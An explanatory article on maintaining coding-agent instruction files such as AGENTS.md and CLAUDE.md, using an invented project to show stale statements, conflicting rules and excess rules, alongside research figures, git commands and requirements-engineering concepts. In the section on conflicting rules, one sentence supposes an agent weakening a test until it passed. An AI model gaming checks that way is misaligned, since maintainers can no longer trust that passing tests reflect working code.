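# Maintaining agent instruction files: growth, stale rules, contradictions and repair

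## What agent instruction files are and how they go wrong

An agent instruction file is a text file that gives standing guidance to a coding agent. Developers keep it in the repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code and the record of its changes, and the agent loads it before starting work. The two most common names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. A typical file holds the command that runs the tests, a brief outline of the folder layout, conventions for naming and formatting, and some prohibitions.

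A coding agent is a language model together with software, called the harness, that lets it act on a repository. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are two harnesses. Bolin (2026) describes the cycle that a harness runs in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and other text and sends it to the model. If the model calls a tool, for instance to run a shell command or edit a file, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies to the user without calling a tool. All of this text has to fit in the context window, the limit on how much the model can handle in one query.

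The model doesn't remember earlier sessions. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session begins with an empty context window, so any information the agent needs about the project has to be loaded again. Claude Code does keep some notes between sessions, but they stay on one machine, while a team shares what is in the repository. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) compares agents with human contributors, who learn a project's norms over time as colleagues review their code. An agent often starts a task without that history, so projects write the norms down.

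Users add instructions to these files piecemeal. Anthropic advises adding to the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, when a code review catches something Claude should have known, or when a user types a correction they already typed last session. It also advises reviewing the files "periodically" to take lines out, but nothing in the ordinary working day prompts anyone to do so.

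### Formats and adoption

Tool makers each began with their own file name and have since moved towards AGENTS.md. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the formats of five tools from their documentation. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists the several formats Copilot accepts.

| Tool | Instruction files it reads in a repository |
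|---|---|
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md`, `CLAUDE.local.md`, `.claude/rules/`; `AGENTS.md` where there is no `CLAUDE.md` |
| Codex CLI | `AGENTS.md`, `AGENTS.override.md` |
| GitHub Copilot | `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, `.github/instructions/`; also `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md` |
| Cursor | `AGENTS.md`, `.cursor/rules/`; the older `.cursorrules` is deprecated |
| Gemini CLI | `GEMINI.md` |

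Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories on 27 November 2026, up from about 20,000 in August 2025. About half (719,000) were at the top level of a repository. The count includes many small and personal projects. Zarzycki checked 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. In late 2025, Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, found instruction files in only 5% of 10,000 mature projects. The two samples differ, so the gap between 5% and 26.3% is only a rough measure of growth. Instruction files are sometimes removed too. Sharma notes that OpenAI's own Codex repository dropped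 its root AGENTS.md and all its other local guidance for agents at the end of September 2026.

### How Claude Code loads instructions

Maintainers need to know the loading order because a correct line can fail to reach the agent, and a line everyone has forgotten can still reach it every day. As of late November 2026, Anthropic documents the following sequence for Claude Code.

1. An organisation's centrally managed CLAUDE.md comes first, if the organisation has installed one.
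2. The user's own file, `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, comes next. It applies to every project on that machine. Personal rule files in `~/.claude/rules/` also load ahead of the project's rules.
3. Claude Code then takes every CLAUDE.md from the top of the file system down to the directory where the user started it. In each directory, a private CLAUDE.local.md follows the shared file.
4. Rule files in the project's `.claude/rules/` folder load at launch too, unless they carry a path condition.
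5. During the session, a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory loads once Claude reads or edits another file there. A path-scoped rule, which opens with a short header listing the files it concerns, loads once Claude touches a matching file.

Claude Code joins all these texts end to end without replacing any of them. If a user's rule and a project's rule conflict, Claude may follow either.

Any of the files can import another with a line such as `@docs/style.md`. Claude Code expands the import when it loads the file, and follows nested imports to a depth of four. Splitting a long file this way makes it tidier for human readers but saves no space in the context window. Path-scoped rules do save space, but their path patterns can go out of date. If someone renames `src/api/` without updating the pattern, the rule stops applying without warning.

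Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md directly in version 2.1.277, which Zarzycki dates to 18 September 2026. Before then, projects that wanted one file for all tools added a CLAUDE.md that imported or linked to AGENTS.md, and many still have one. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. The user's personal file under `~/.claude/` doesn't count. If a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that has only AGENTS.md, Claude Code therefore stops reading the team's file for that developer but still reads it for colleagues. A setting makes Claude Code read both.

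The model receives the text as a user message after the system prompt, which holds the vendor's own instructions. Anthropic describes the text as context that Claude tries to follow, with no guarantee of strict compliance, and recommends a hook (a script that the harness runs at a fixed point) for anything that must happen every time. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) likewise treats an instruction in a project file as a preference and only a permission rule in the harness as a control.

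When the context window fills up during a long session, the harness compacts the conversation, replacing it with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code then rereads the root CLAUDE.md and the unscoped rules from disk and reinserts them, so a correction saved mid-session takes effect by then at the latest. Nested files and path-scoped rules are summarized with the rest of the conversation and return only when Claude next touches a matching file, so the agent may be working without them until then. Anthropic recommends moving any rule that must persist to the root file, which is sensible but makes root files longer.

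### How Codex CLI loads instructions

Codex collects its instructions once, when it starts. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it looks first in the user's `~/.codex` folder, then in each directory from the project root down to the one where the user launched it, taking at most one file from each. If either place has an AGENTS.override.md, Codex ignores the AGENTS.md beside it. A team can use an override for a temporary change, but if they forget to remove it, later edits to that AGENTS.md have no effect.

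Codex stops searching for instruction files at the launch directory. An AGENTS.md deeper in the tree stays out of the prompt unless the model opens it, whereas Claude Code loads a nested CLAUDE.md when it reaches that folder. Codex also stops adding files once their total size reaches 32 KiB, a limit that users can raise. It adds files from the root downwards, so if the root file is too long, Codex leaves out the most specific guidance first.

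According to OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, each file becomes a separate message under a heading that names its directory. The messages come near the top of the conversation, before the user's request, and carry the "user" role. Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant, so an instruction file has the same priority as the user's request and a lower priority than the vendor's own text. OpenAI states that files closer to the launch directory override earlier ones "because they appear later in the combined prompt". This is a claim about how the model will behave, since the prompt still contains both passages and only the override file removes anything.

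Codex also compacts long sessions, replacing the old conversation with a shorter list of items. Charley Cunningham's change to the Codex code, preserved in the fork *Agent IDE*, makes the harness insert the full context again on the next regular turn. That context would include the instruction files, going by Bolin's account of the initial prompt. Someone who has just corrected a file should still restart Codex, because each run rebuilds the instruction chain. OpenAI recommends a restart when instructions look out of date.

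### Stale statements, conflicting rules and excess rules

The invented project `tally` is a small Python program that adds up expense files. Several people have added to its AGENTS.md over a year, and the file now has eight lines.

```
1  tally adds up expense files in several currencies.
2  Run the tests with `pytest tally/tests`.
3  Add a new test in tests/ with every change.
4  Use print() for progress messages.
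5  Format code with Black before committing.
6  Never cache exchange rates between runs.
7  Do not edit anything in tests/.
8  Write clean, readable code.
```

The CLAUDE.md next to it has two lines, the import `@AGENTS.md` and the instruction "Format code with YAPF before committing." Black and YAPF both format Python code automatically, but in different styles.

Some of these lines are descriptions of the project, which anyone can check against the repository. Line 1 is a true description. Line 2 is written as a command, but it also contains the description that the tests are in `tally/tests`. Most of the other lines are rules, which require or forbid something. Rules make up about half of the statements in Zarzycki's census.

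**Stale statements.** A stale statement was correct when someone wrote it, but a later change to the project made it wrong. The maintainers of `tally` moved its tests from `tally/tests` to `tests/`, so an agent that runs the command in line 2 gets an error. It then looks around and probably finds the new folder, after wasting a few steps. Line 4 is worse. The maintainers switched the program's progress messages from `print()` to Python's `logging` module, which lets users filter messages or send them to a file. `print()` still works, so an agent that obeys line 4 sees no error, and each time it does so it adds back the kind of call the maintainers removed. An agent is quite likely to obey, since OpenAI trained its Codex model to follow these files closely, according to the *Codex Prompting Guide*. A maintainer finds stale statements by comparing the file with the code.

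**Conflicting rules.** Lines 3 and 7 form a contradiction, meaning two rules that no single action can satisfy when both apply. Line 3 requires a new test in `tests/` for every change, and line 7 forbids touching `tests/`. Each rule makes sense alone. Someone may have written line 7 after watching an agent weaken a test until it passed. In Zarzycki's census, 4.9% of the files with rules on test writing forbid that practice. The contradiction is easy to see in eight lines, but the median set of instructions in the census is 818 words long, and one in ten exceeds 3,000. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions, so two sessions on the same task can end differently.

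The two files name different formatters, and whether an agent sees the conflict depends on which files it loads. Codex reads only AGENTS.md and uses Black. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, which imports AGENTS.md, so it sees both Black and YAPF. Without the import, Claude Code would by default see only YAPF. Neither agent would then see a contradiction, but each would keep reformatting the other's work. Divergence is the broader term for two passages that would lead agents to act differently, whether or not they strictly contradict each other. Most projects with both files avoid this problem by pointing one file at the other, but Zarzycki found 598 repositories that keep separate content in each, about one in ten of the repositories with instructions.

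**Excess rules.** An excess rule is one that could be removed without making the agent's work worse. Line 8 is the obvious candidate, since a current model hardly needs to be told to write readable code. OpenAI applies the same test to the rules that guide Codex in code review: "If removing a rule would not change the review, leave it out." An excess rule can be true and conflict with nothing, but it still takes up space in every session. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file and warns that Claude follows instructions less well in longer files, though its page gives no measurements for this. Whether a rule is excess depends on what the agent would do without it, so reading the file or the code will not settle the question.

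That question is hard to answer for line 6, because nobody on the project remembers why caching exchange rates is forbidden. The rule may have been a response to a bug, since fixed, that produced totals from last week's rates. Or the company that supplies the rates may not allow customers to store them, in which case deleting the line could put the project in breach of contract. The wording of the line doesn't show which explanation is right. Most rules have the same problem. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives give no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of theirs.

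## Reading a file's edit history

Projects keep instruction files in Git, the version-control program behind GitHub. Git records each saved set of changes as a commit, with its author, its date and the lines added or deleted. From these commits a maintainer can find out how often people edit the file, how many people edit it, whether they mostly add or delete lines, whether they edit it together with the code, and how long ago they last edited it. Researchers have measured the same things in thousands of repositories, so a maintainer can compare one file with many others.

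### Commands for the five measures

```
# Number of edits, and lines added and deleted in each
git log --follow --numstat --format='%h %as %an' -- AGENTS.md

# Edits per author
git log --follow --format='%an' -- AGENTS.md | sort | uniq -c

# Other files in the same commits (co-change)
git log --full-diff --name-only --format='%n%h' -- AGENTS.md

# Date of the last edit, then commits to the code since that edit
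git log -1 --format='%h %as' -- AGENTS.md
git rev-list --count <hash>..HEAD -- tally tests
```

The `--follow` option includes commits from before the file was renamed. The `--full-diff` option makes Git list every file changed in each commit, not just AGENTS.md. In the last command, `<hash>` stands for the identifier printed by the line above it, and `tally tests` stands for the folders that hold the code.

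Commit and line counts are easy to misread. The commit count includes the commit that created the file, so two commits mean one later edit. Git counts a reworded line as one deletion plus one addition. Some teams squash each pull request (a proposed change others can review before it joins the main code) into a single commit, which can make five edits look like one. Automated build systems often download only the latest commit, so every file in that copy appears to have been created in that commit.

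Some of an instruction file's history may also be recorded under another file name. In 784 repositories of Zarzycki's census, either AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md is a symbolic link to the other, and Git records no change to the link when someone edits the file it points to. In 337 repositories, developers first wrote the instructions in CLAUDE.md and later reduced that file to a pointer to AGENTS.md, so the early history of the rules may be recorded under CLAUDE.md.

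### A worked reading

Here is an invented history for the eight lines of `tally`'s AGENTS.md.

| Date | Author | Added | Deleted | Change | Code in the same commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-11-20 | Ana | 4 | 0 | First version: overview, test command, `print()`, readable code | none |
| 2026-02-03 | Ben | 1 | 0 | Format with Black | none |
| 2026-03-17 | Ana | 1 | 1 | Overview now mentions several currencies | `tally/rates.py` |
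| 2026-04-22 | Chen | 1 | 0 | Never cache exchange rates | `tally/rates.py` |
| 2026-06-09 | Ana | 1 | 0 | Add a new test in `tests/` with every change | none |
| 2026-08-30 | Ben | 1 | 0 | Do not edit anything in `tests/` | none |

Three people made six commits to the file, adding nine lines and deleting one. Two of those commits also changed code. By 5 December 2026, the file had gone 97 days without an edit, and the code had had 41 commits in that time.

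The file had five edits in the nine months after its creation, but nobody has ever removed a rule. The only deletion was a rewording. The maintainers moved the tests to `tests/` on 12 May and replaced `print()` with `logging` on 21 July, but did not update AGENTS.md in either commit. In June, Ana added a line with the correct folder directly below the command that still named the old one. She was adding a rule and had no particular reason to reread the others.

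### How often projects edit their files

The largest collection of these histories comes from Cardoen, Mens and Decan, in *GHAgentFiles*. They searched 165,281 established GitHub repositories and found files for coding agents in 27,717 of them, with 401,873 revisions up to 1 July 2026. Besides instruction files, these include skills, which are reusable guides to one kind of task, and definitions of subagents, the specialised helpers that a main agent can hand work to. Instruction files account for 239,240 of the revisions across 72,100 files, an average of 3.3 per file, counting the file's creation.

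The number of changes per file varies widely around the average. Of the 155 AGENTS.md files that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues examined, half had never changed and 23% had changed once, while ten had at least ten commits. One project, neomjs/neo, changed its file 49 times in 19 days.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories where coding agents had contributed. In that sample, 67.0% of the CLAUDE.md files, 59.8% of the Copilot files and 59.4% of the AGENTS.md files had more than one commit. The median gap between edits was about one day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md and about three days for Copilot's file. These medians mostly reflect the most frequently edited files, because a file with fifty commits contributes forty-nine gaps and a file with one commit contributes none. They therefore don't show whether a month without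 an edit is unusual for a typical file.

### Why the neglect figures disagree

Published figures give mixed evidence on whether projects maintain these files. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of instruction sets (a repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md taken together) had edits after creation. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that companies never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration "artifacts" after first committing them.

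*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) traced the edits to 448 files through 943 pull requests. Three other studies cover Cursor and similar AI code editors: *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) and *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026).

| Source | Sample | What counts as one case | Share edited after creation |
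|---|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | 5,942 popular, active open-source repositories | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md together | 81.8% |
| *Beyond the Prompt* | 401 repositories with Cursor rules | The folder of rules | 70% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 1,925 repositories that use coding agents | One file | 59–67%, by format |
| Shanto and colleagues | 283 repositories that use coding agents | One file, edits in agents' pull requests only | 60% |
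| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | Mature open-source projects, late 2025 | One AGENTS.md file | 50% |
| *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* | 83 projects built with AI code editors | One rule file | 36% |
| *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* | Open-source projects on GitHub | One `.cursorrules` file | 33% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Private repositories of 27 companies | One "artifact" of any of nine kinds | 26% |

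**Type of artifact.** The 73.8% is a share of artifacts, many of which are not instruction files. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues validated 1,046 artifacts in nine categories, including rules, settings, design documents, reusable commands, named agents and skills. They don't say whether the 73.8% is a share of all 1,046 or only of the artifacts in the 196 repositories whose histories they reconstructed.

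The 38 repositories with named agents, commands or skills average 15.8 artifacts each, or about 600 of the 1,046, so the figure depends heavily on a few dozen elaborately configured repositories. A twenty-line command that does one job may never need an edit. Skills and subagent definitions are also revised less in the GHAgentFiles data, averaging 1.3 and 1.1 revisions after creation, compared with 2.3 for instruction files. Part of that gap must be due to age, since skills only appeared in October 2025.

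Counting by repository can give a higher edit rate than counting by file, because a repository with several files counts as maintained as soon as someone edits one of them. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, 36% of the files had been modified at least once, but 55 of the 83 projects (66%) had at least one such file. Zarzycki's figure also drops when counted by file, to 80.0% for AGENTS.md and 67.7% for CLAUDE.md. The CLAUDE.md figure is probably lower partly because many of those files only point to AGENTS.md and have nothing to update.

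Older files have had more time to be edited. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues gathered their files in late 2025, when the AGENTS.md format was new. When Zarzycki ran a census in October 2026, 58% of the adopting projects had had an instruction file since before May. Age is the most likely reason that the share of edited AGENTS.md files is 50% in the first study and 80.0% in the second, although the samples also differ. The company data run only to February 2026, so an artifact created that January had only a few weeks to change. Neither Zarzycki's share nor the company figure is adjusted for age.

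Shanto and colleagues took their edits from a dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted, so it leaves out changes that developers made by hand and pushed directly. Their finding that 40.4% of files have a single recorded event therefore doesn't mean that 40.4% were never edited. Zarzycki's method can understate or overstate maintenance. It doesn't follow renames, so a renamed file loses its earlier edits. It also covers only files that still exist, and 19% of the instruction files in GHAgentFiles had disappeared by the latest snapshot. If projects tend to delete the files they neglect, leaving out deleted files makes maintenance look better than it was.

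The `.cursorrules` files seem to come from much smaller projects than the popular repositories in Zarzycki's census. Of these files, 95.8% had a single contributor, and 40.7% were added within a day of their repository's creation.

The two headline figures don't conflict once you account for these differences. Most instruction files in popular, active open-source projects get edited. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues don't report companies' own AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files separately, so how often companies edit them is unknown.

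### What people change, and what prompts them

People mostly add to instruction files. In the commits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues analysed, the median edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every format. They also labelled a random sample of 100 later commits by hand, of which 66 added instructions and 32 revised existing ones. Only 19 of the 139 labels they assigned were for deletions. Eight of the commits were pure tidying, such as reformatting, so edits usually change the instructions themselves.

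Shanto and colleagues counted 4,297 additions and 1,099 deletions of section headings, though some of the additions may be the first versions of files. They also calculated a churn ratio, the share of changed lines in an edit that are deletions. The median was zero for AGENTS.md and Copilot files and 0.014 for CLAUDE.md, but 0.399 for the old `.cursorrules` format. For `tally`, the ratio is 0.5 in March and zero in all other commits, so its median is also zero.

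The same researchers sorted edits into three groups by context. They called an edit reactive if it came within 14 days after a failed or heavily reviewed agent pull request. The other edits were either co-changes, made in the same pull request as code, or independent updates.

- **AGENTS.md:** 52.5% of edits were independent.
- **CLAUDE.md:** 65.2% were co-changes.
- **Copilot instructions:** 48.2% were reactive.
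- **`.cursorrules`:** 54.2% were co-changes.

These categories don't establish why an edit was made, as Shanto and colleagues caution. A repository that uses agents heavily will have a rejected pull request in almost any two-week period, so an edit can count as reactive by coincidence. The sample probably inflates co-change too, because agents usually open pull requests to change code.

The co-change rate is the share of edits to the instruction file that came with code changes. Even when accurate, it doesn't measure whether the file keeps up with the code. To judge that, a maintainer needs to know how many of the code changes that made a line wrong came with a correction. In `tally`, two of the six edits came with code changes, which looks respectable, but neither of the two code changes that required a correction came with one.

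*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* examines 1,540 changes to individual rules and identifies a reason for 511 of them from the commit message and the other files in the commit. Of those 511, 29% extended the rules to new parts of the project or new editor features, and 26% added background knowledge. Another 19% updated a rule to match changed code, 6% were corrections made after the AI had misbehaved, and only nine changes removed obsolete or redundant rules.

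In the same paper's survey of 99 developers, 78% named correction as a reason for changing rules. The survey and the mined commits measure different things. Respondents could tick several reasons, and someone who had corrected the AI once counted as much as someone who did it weekly. Two-thirds of the mined changes had no identifiable reason, and a developer who hurriedly adds "never do X" may well not explain it in the commit message. The survey is probably the better guide to why people open the file, and the commits to what they change in it. Even corrections mostly add text, since 22 of the 32 in the sample were new rules.

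*How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to sort edits from a pool of more than 10,000 commits into the standard categories of software maintenance. One category, adaptive maintenance, covers updates made to keep up with a changed environment. The paper has no results yet.

### Who makes the edits

Shanto and colleagues found a median of one author per file in every format. On average, the most active author made 96.2% of the recorded edits to an AGENTS.md file and 88.5% of those to a Copilot file. These counts leave out colleagues who edited by hand, so the editing may be less concentrated than this. In the company repositories, an average of 3.4 people had worked on AI configurations that included named agents, commands or skills, compared with averages of 1.0 to 1.5 for those that didn't. When a file has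 one author, that person may be the only one who knows why a rule is there.

Coding agents edit the files too. Zarzycki found an AI marker on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched these files, and 36.4% of instruction sets had at least one marked edit after creation. A marker is a trace that a tool leaves in the commit, typically a line at the end of the message naming the agent as co-author. A maintainer can list the commits that Claude signed like this:

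```
git log -i --grep='co-authored-by: claude' --oneline -- AGENTS.md
```

The 24.5% is a lower bound on commits made with AI help, and it mostly reflects one tool, Claude Code. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the requests that 1,886 releases of five harnesses send to their models. In 492 of 493 Claude Code releases, the request includes an instruction to add a co-author line to commits. OpenCode dropped a similar instruction in August 2025, and the captured requests of Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code contain none. An edit by Codex will therefore often look like an edit by the developer who ran it. Consistent with this, in Zarzycki's census, 88.0% of the projects with a recent AI-marked commit had a Claude marker. Some projects also forbid the markers, including 7.5% of those with rules on commit messages.

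Survey answers suggest that commit markers greatly undercount AI use in writing rules. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* reports that 71 of 99 developers said they generate rules with AI and then refine them. Zarzycki found that only 17.7% of instruction sets were created in a commit marked as involving AI. The two groups use different tools, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure how much AI use goes unmarked.

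A marker can also overstate the agent's role, because it applies to the whole commit, which may contain a rule that a developer typed by hand and Claude only committed. A maintainer who wants to know where a rule came from should first ask the person who ran the session, whether or not the commit has a marker.

### Edit counts and stale statements

None of these measures detects a stale statement. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that this is because the code changes while the wording of the line stays the same. The commit that made `tally`'s `print()` rule stale appears in the code's history but not in the instruction file's.

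An unedited file can be entirely correct. If it contains one build command and the build hasn't changed in two years, there was nothing to edit. The `.cursorrules` study found that most repositories stayed active after the last change to the file, so those files could have gone stale, but this doesn't show that they did. A frequently edited file can also be stale, because a typical edit adds a few lines and leaves the older ones alone. The date of the last edit is then the date of the newest line, and is weak evidence of whether the rest is current.

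The ages of individual lines are more useful, and `git blame --date=short AGENTS.md` shows the date each line last changed. In `tally` the oldest lines are 2, 4 and 8, all from November 2025. Two of them are stale, and the third, about readable code, is probably unnecessary. Line 5, the Black rule, is only eleven weeks younger and still matches how the project formats its code. A maintainer can use the dates to decide which lines to check first, but has to compare each line with the code to find out whether it is still true.

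## Separating rules from descriptions and recording where each came from

Comparing a line in an instruction file with the code can show that the line is wrong only if the line is meant to describe the code. Suppose a file says "Every public function has a docstring" (a short explanation at the top of the function), and an agent finds forty functions without one. The repository doesn't show whether the author meant to describe the code or set a standard. If the sentence was a description, a maintainer should correct it. If it was a standard, it should stay, and the forty functions need docstrings.

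A maintainer therefore has to sort the statements in a file into rules and descriptions before checking them. Anyone can check a description against the repository, but only someone with authority over a rule, such as a lead developer or a lawyer who knows a supplier's contract, can confirm it. Code that breaks a rule shows only that people aren't following it. They may have dropped the rule on purpose and forgotten to delete the line, or they may have been careless.

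### Facts and wishes in requirements engineering

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system should do. Its standard account of the distinction between rules and descriptions is Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues better.

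The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises two terms borrowed from grammar. An indicative statement describes the world as it would be without the new machine, or in spite of it. An optative statement describes the world as people would like the machine to make it. Requirements are optative, while knowledge about the setting where the machine will work is indicative.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the example of a lift. The customer wants the lift to come to a floor when someone presses the button there. The control program can't move the car itself. It can only switch a motor and read sensors, so it relies on facts about the equipment. One such fact is that the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor stops. The engineer uses these facts to write a specification, which tells the program when to operate the switch. Jackson writes the relationship like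 this:

```
E, S ⊢ R
```

E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol means that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. If E is false, the program can follow S and still fail to achieve R. For example, if a mechanic fits a stronger brake that stops the car after 4 inches, the program still switches the motor off at the same point, and the car now stops about 4 inches below the floor.

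The University of Washington's *Principle of Uniform Mood* points out that facts and wishes are easy to confuse because both are true when everything works, and it recommends separating them entirely in a specification. The University of Washington's *Optative or indicative?* gives the example of the minimum distance between aircraft in an air traffic control system. An author who states that distance as a fact can no longer state the requirements meant to ensure it.

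### Commands that contain a description

In an instruction file, the repository takes the place of the lift equipment and the agent takes the place of the control program. Many lines are specifications in Jackson's sense, because they tell the agent what to do and leave the underlying fact and wish unstated. Two lines from `tally` come apart like this:

| | Line 2 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the maintainers want | The agent runs the tests | New progress messages work like the existing ones |
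| What they took as given | The tests are in `tally/tests` | The program uses `print()` |
| What the line tells the agent | Run `pytest tally/tests` | Use `print()` |

When the maintainers moved the tests in May, the middle row became false for line 2, but they still wanted what is in the top row. The right repair is to rewrite the command, because deleting the line would remove what the maintainers wanted along with the error. A maintainer can also make the line rely on fewer assumptions. Plain `pytest` searches for the tests itself, so "Run the tests with `pytest`" would still have been correct after the move.

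Line 4 is less certain. Ana may have asked for `print()` because the rest of the program used it. If so, the July switch to `logging` made the line stale. But she may have had another reason, such as a separate program that reads the output, and in that case the switch was a mistake. The first explanation is much more likely because the maintainers made the switch across the whole program, but asking Ana would settle the question.

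To tell whether a line is a rule or a description, a maintainer can ask which should change if the line and the code disagree. It is a rule if the code should change and a description if the line should change, even if its author worded it as a command. If the answer differs between parts of the line, it is best to split the line.

Unlike the lift's control program, which doesn't alter the lift, a coding agent alters the repository that the file describes. Each `print()` call that an agent adds because of line 4 makes line 4 look slightly more accurate. A maintainer who only counts the calls could conclude that the project still uses `print()`, so the dates of the calls matter as well as their number.

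Jackson applies the same distinction to people and programs, which have their own properties as well as properties that others require of them. A rule in an instruction file, such as "Write clean, readable code", often depends on an assumption about how the model behaves. That assumption can become false when the team changes models, even if the repository stays the same.

### How much of a file is rules

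Zarzycki sorted the statements of real instruction files into these kinds. Besides having at least 1,000 stars, each of the 22,854 repositories in the census had to meet three conditions on 16 October 2026:

- Someone had pushed changes to it in the previous 90 days.
- It was neither a copy of another project nor archived.
- Its main language was one of thirteen, including Python, TypeScript and Java.

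Of these repositories, 6,006 had an instruction file at the root. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, split these files into 341,852 statements, each a single claim or instruction, however many lines it took up. A stronger model, Sonnet 5.5, then classified the statements in a sample of 1,198 files, and Zarzycki weighted the results to represent all the repositories.

On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and 17.6% were references, such as pointers to other documents and bare commands. At least one rule appeared in 98.2% of instruction sets, and at least one description in 88.6%. An average set had about 57 statements, including very roughly 30 rules and 17 descriptions. Comparing a file with the code can therefore directly confirm only a minority of its statements.

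The balance varies by subject.

| Subject area | Repositories with a rule on it | Repositories with any statement on it |
|---|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Build, environment and delivery | 72.6% | 87.6% |
| Agent workflow and conduct | 67.3% | 68.5% |
| Documentation | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| Testing | 60.2% | 76.7% |
| Version control and collaboration | 58.0% | 60.9% |
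| Project knowledge | 54.3% | 86.2% |
| Technical domains | 53.2% | 61.6% |
| Agent tooling | 22.6% | 29.1% |

A large gap between the two percentages means that many projects describe the subject without laying down rules about it. The gap is widest for project knowledge, at 32 points, so that is a good place to start looking for stale descriptions. Statements about conventions and agent conduct nearly always come with rules. In 484 repositories with real content in both files, the share of descriptions was slightly higher in CLAUDE.md than in AGENTS.md, by 6.3 points.

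Many rules are concrete enough for a maintainer to check whether people follow them. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require the Conventional Commits format, which a script can recognise. Of those with rules on pull-request descriptions, 27.2% require a test plan or other evidence of testing. Vague instructions such as `tally`'s line 8 appear in 40.5% of repositories but make up only 3.5% of directives (Zarzycki's term for statements that require, forbid, recommend or permit something). A project can keep following a format that nobody wants any more, so checking compliance doesn't show whether the rule should stay.

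### How reliable the sorting is

Zarzycki also classified 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' answers, fewer than the planned 100 because the work took too long. When references were left out, the hand classification agreed with the models on rule versus description in 82–83% of cases. With references included, Cohen's kappa was only 0.33 to 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

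Agreement on topics was even weaker. The human and the models chose the same broad subject area for 43–50% of statements and the same specific subject for 32–37%. The percentages in the subject table could be quite different if people had done the classifying. The split between rules and descriptions is more reliable, but its percentages are still approximate.

The models agreed with each other much better than with the hand classification. Kappa between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, depending on what they were classifying. If a maintainer has one model sort a file and another confirm the result, their agreement is therefore little evidence that a person would agree. Only one person did the hand classification, so it is also unknown how well two people would agree.

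Part of the difficulty is in the text itself, because "one line often describes, refers and instructs at once", according to Zarzycki, as `tally`'s line 2 does. Zarzycki also reports that a list of commands with comments looked like rules to the human reviewer. This is another reason to split mixed lines, since a single label would hide the part that can go stale.

### How rules lose their origins

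After sorting, a maintainer knows which lines need a person's confirmation, but finding the right person requires a record of where the rule came from. Requirements engineers call this traceability. In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) distinguished between tracing a requirement forward, from the specification to the code and tests that implement it, and tracing it back to the people, meetings and decisions that produced it. From an empirical study, they concluded that tracing back needed more attention because it strongly influences whether a project succeeds.

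They later described "black-box" requirements, which come with no record of earlier versions or of the decisions behind them. These do more harm in long projects, because the people who knew the background leave. The rule against caching exchange rates in `tally` is one example.

Origins tend to go unrecorded because the work and the benefit fall to different people. Chen knew why `tally` needed the caching rule on the day it went in, and had no use for a note. The person who needs the note comes along months later. Git at least keeps the name and the date. The following command lists the commits that added or removed a phrase, with their full messages:

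```
git log -S'cache exchange rates' -- AGENTS.md
```

If the message only reads "update AGENTS.md", the code changed in the same commit is the next best clue.

In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives come without a reason, though 82.9% of instruction sets give at least one. Only 10.8% of sets cite an incident or other evidence. This gap matters because a reason doesn't necessarily show where a rule came from. "Use Black, because consistent formatting makes reviews easier" will sound just as plausible in five years, but it doesn't help anyone find out who decided on Black or whether they still want it. These figures are less certain than the split between rules and descriptions because the human review didn't cover reasons.

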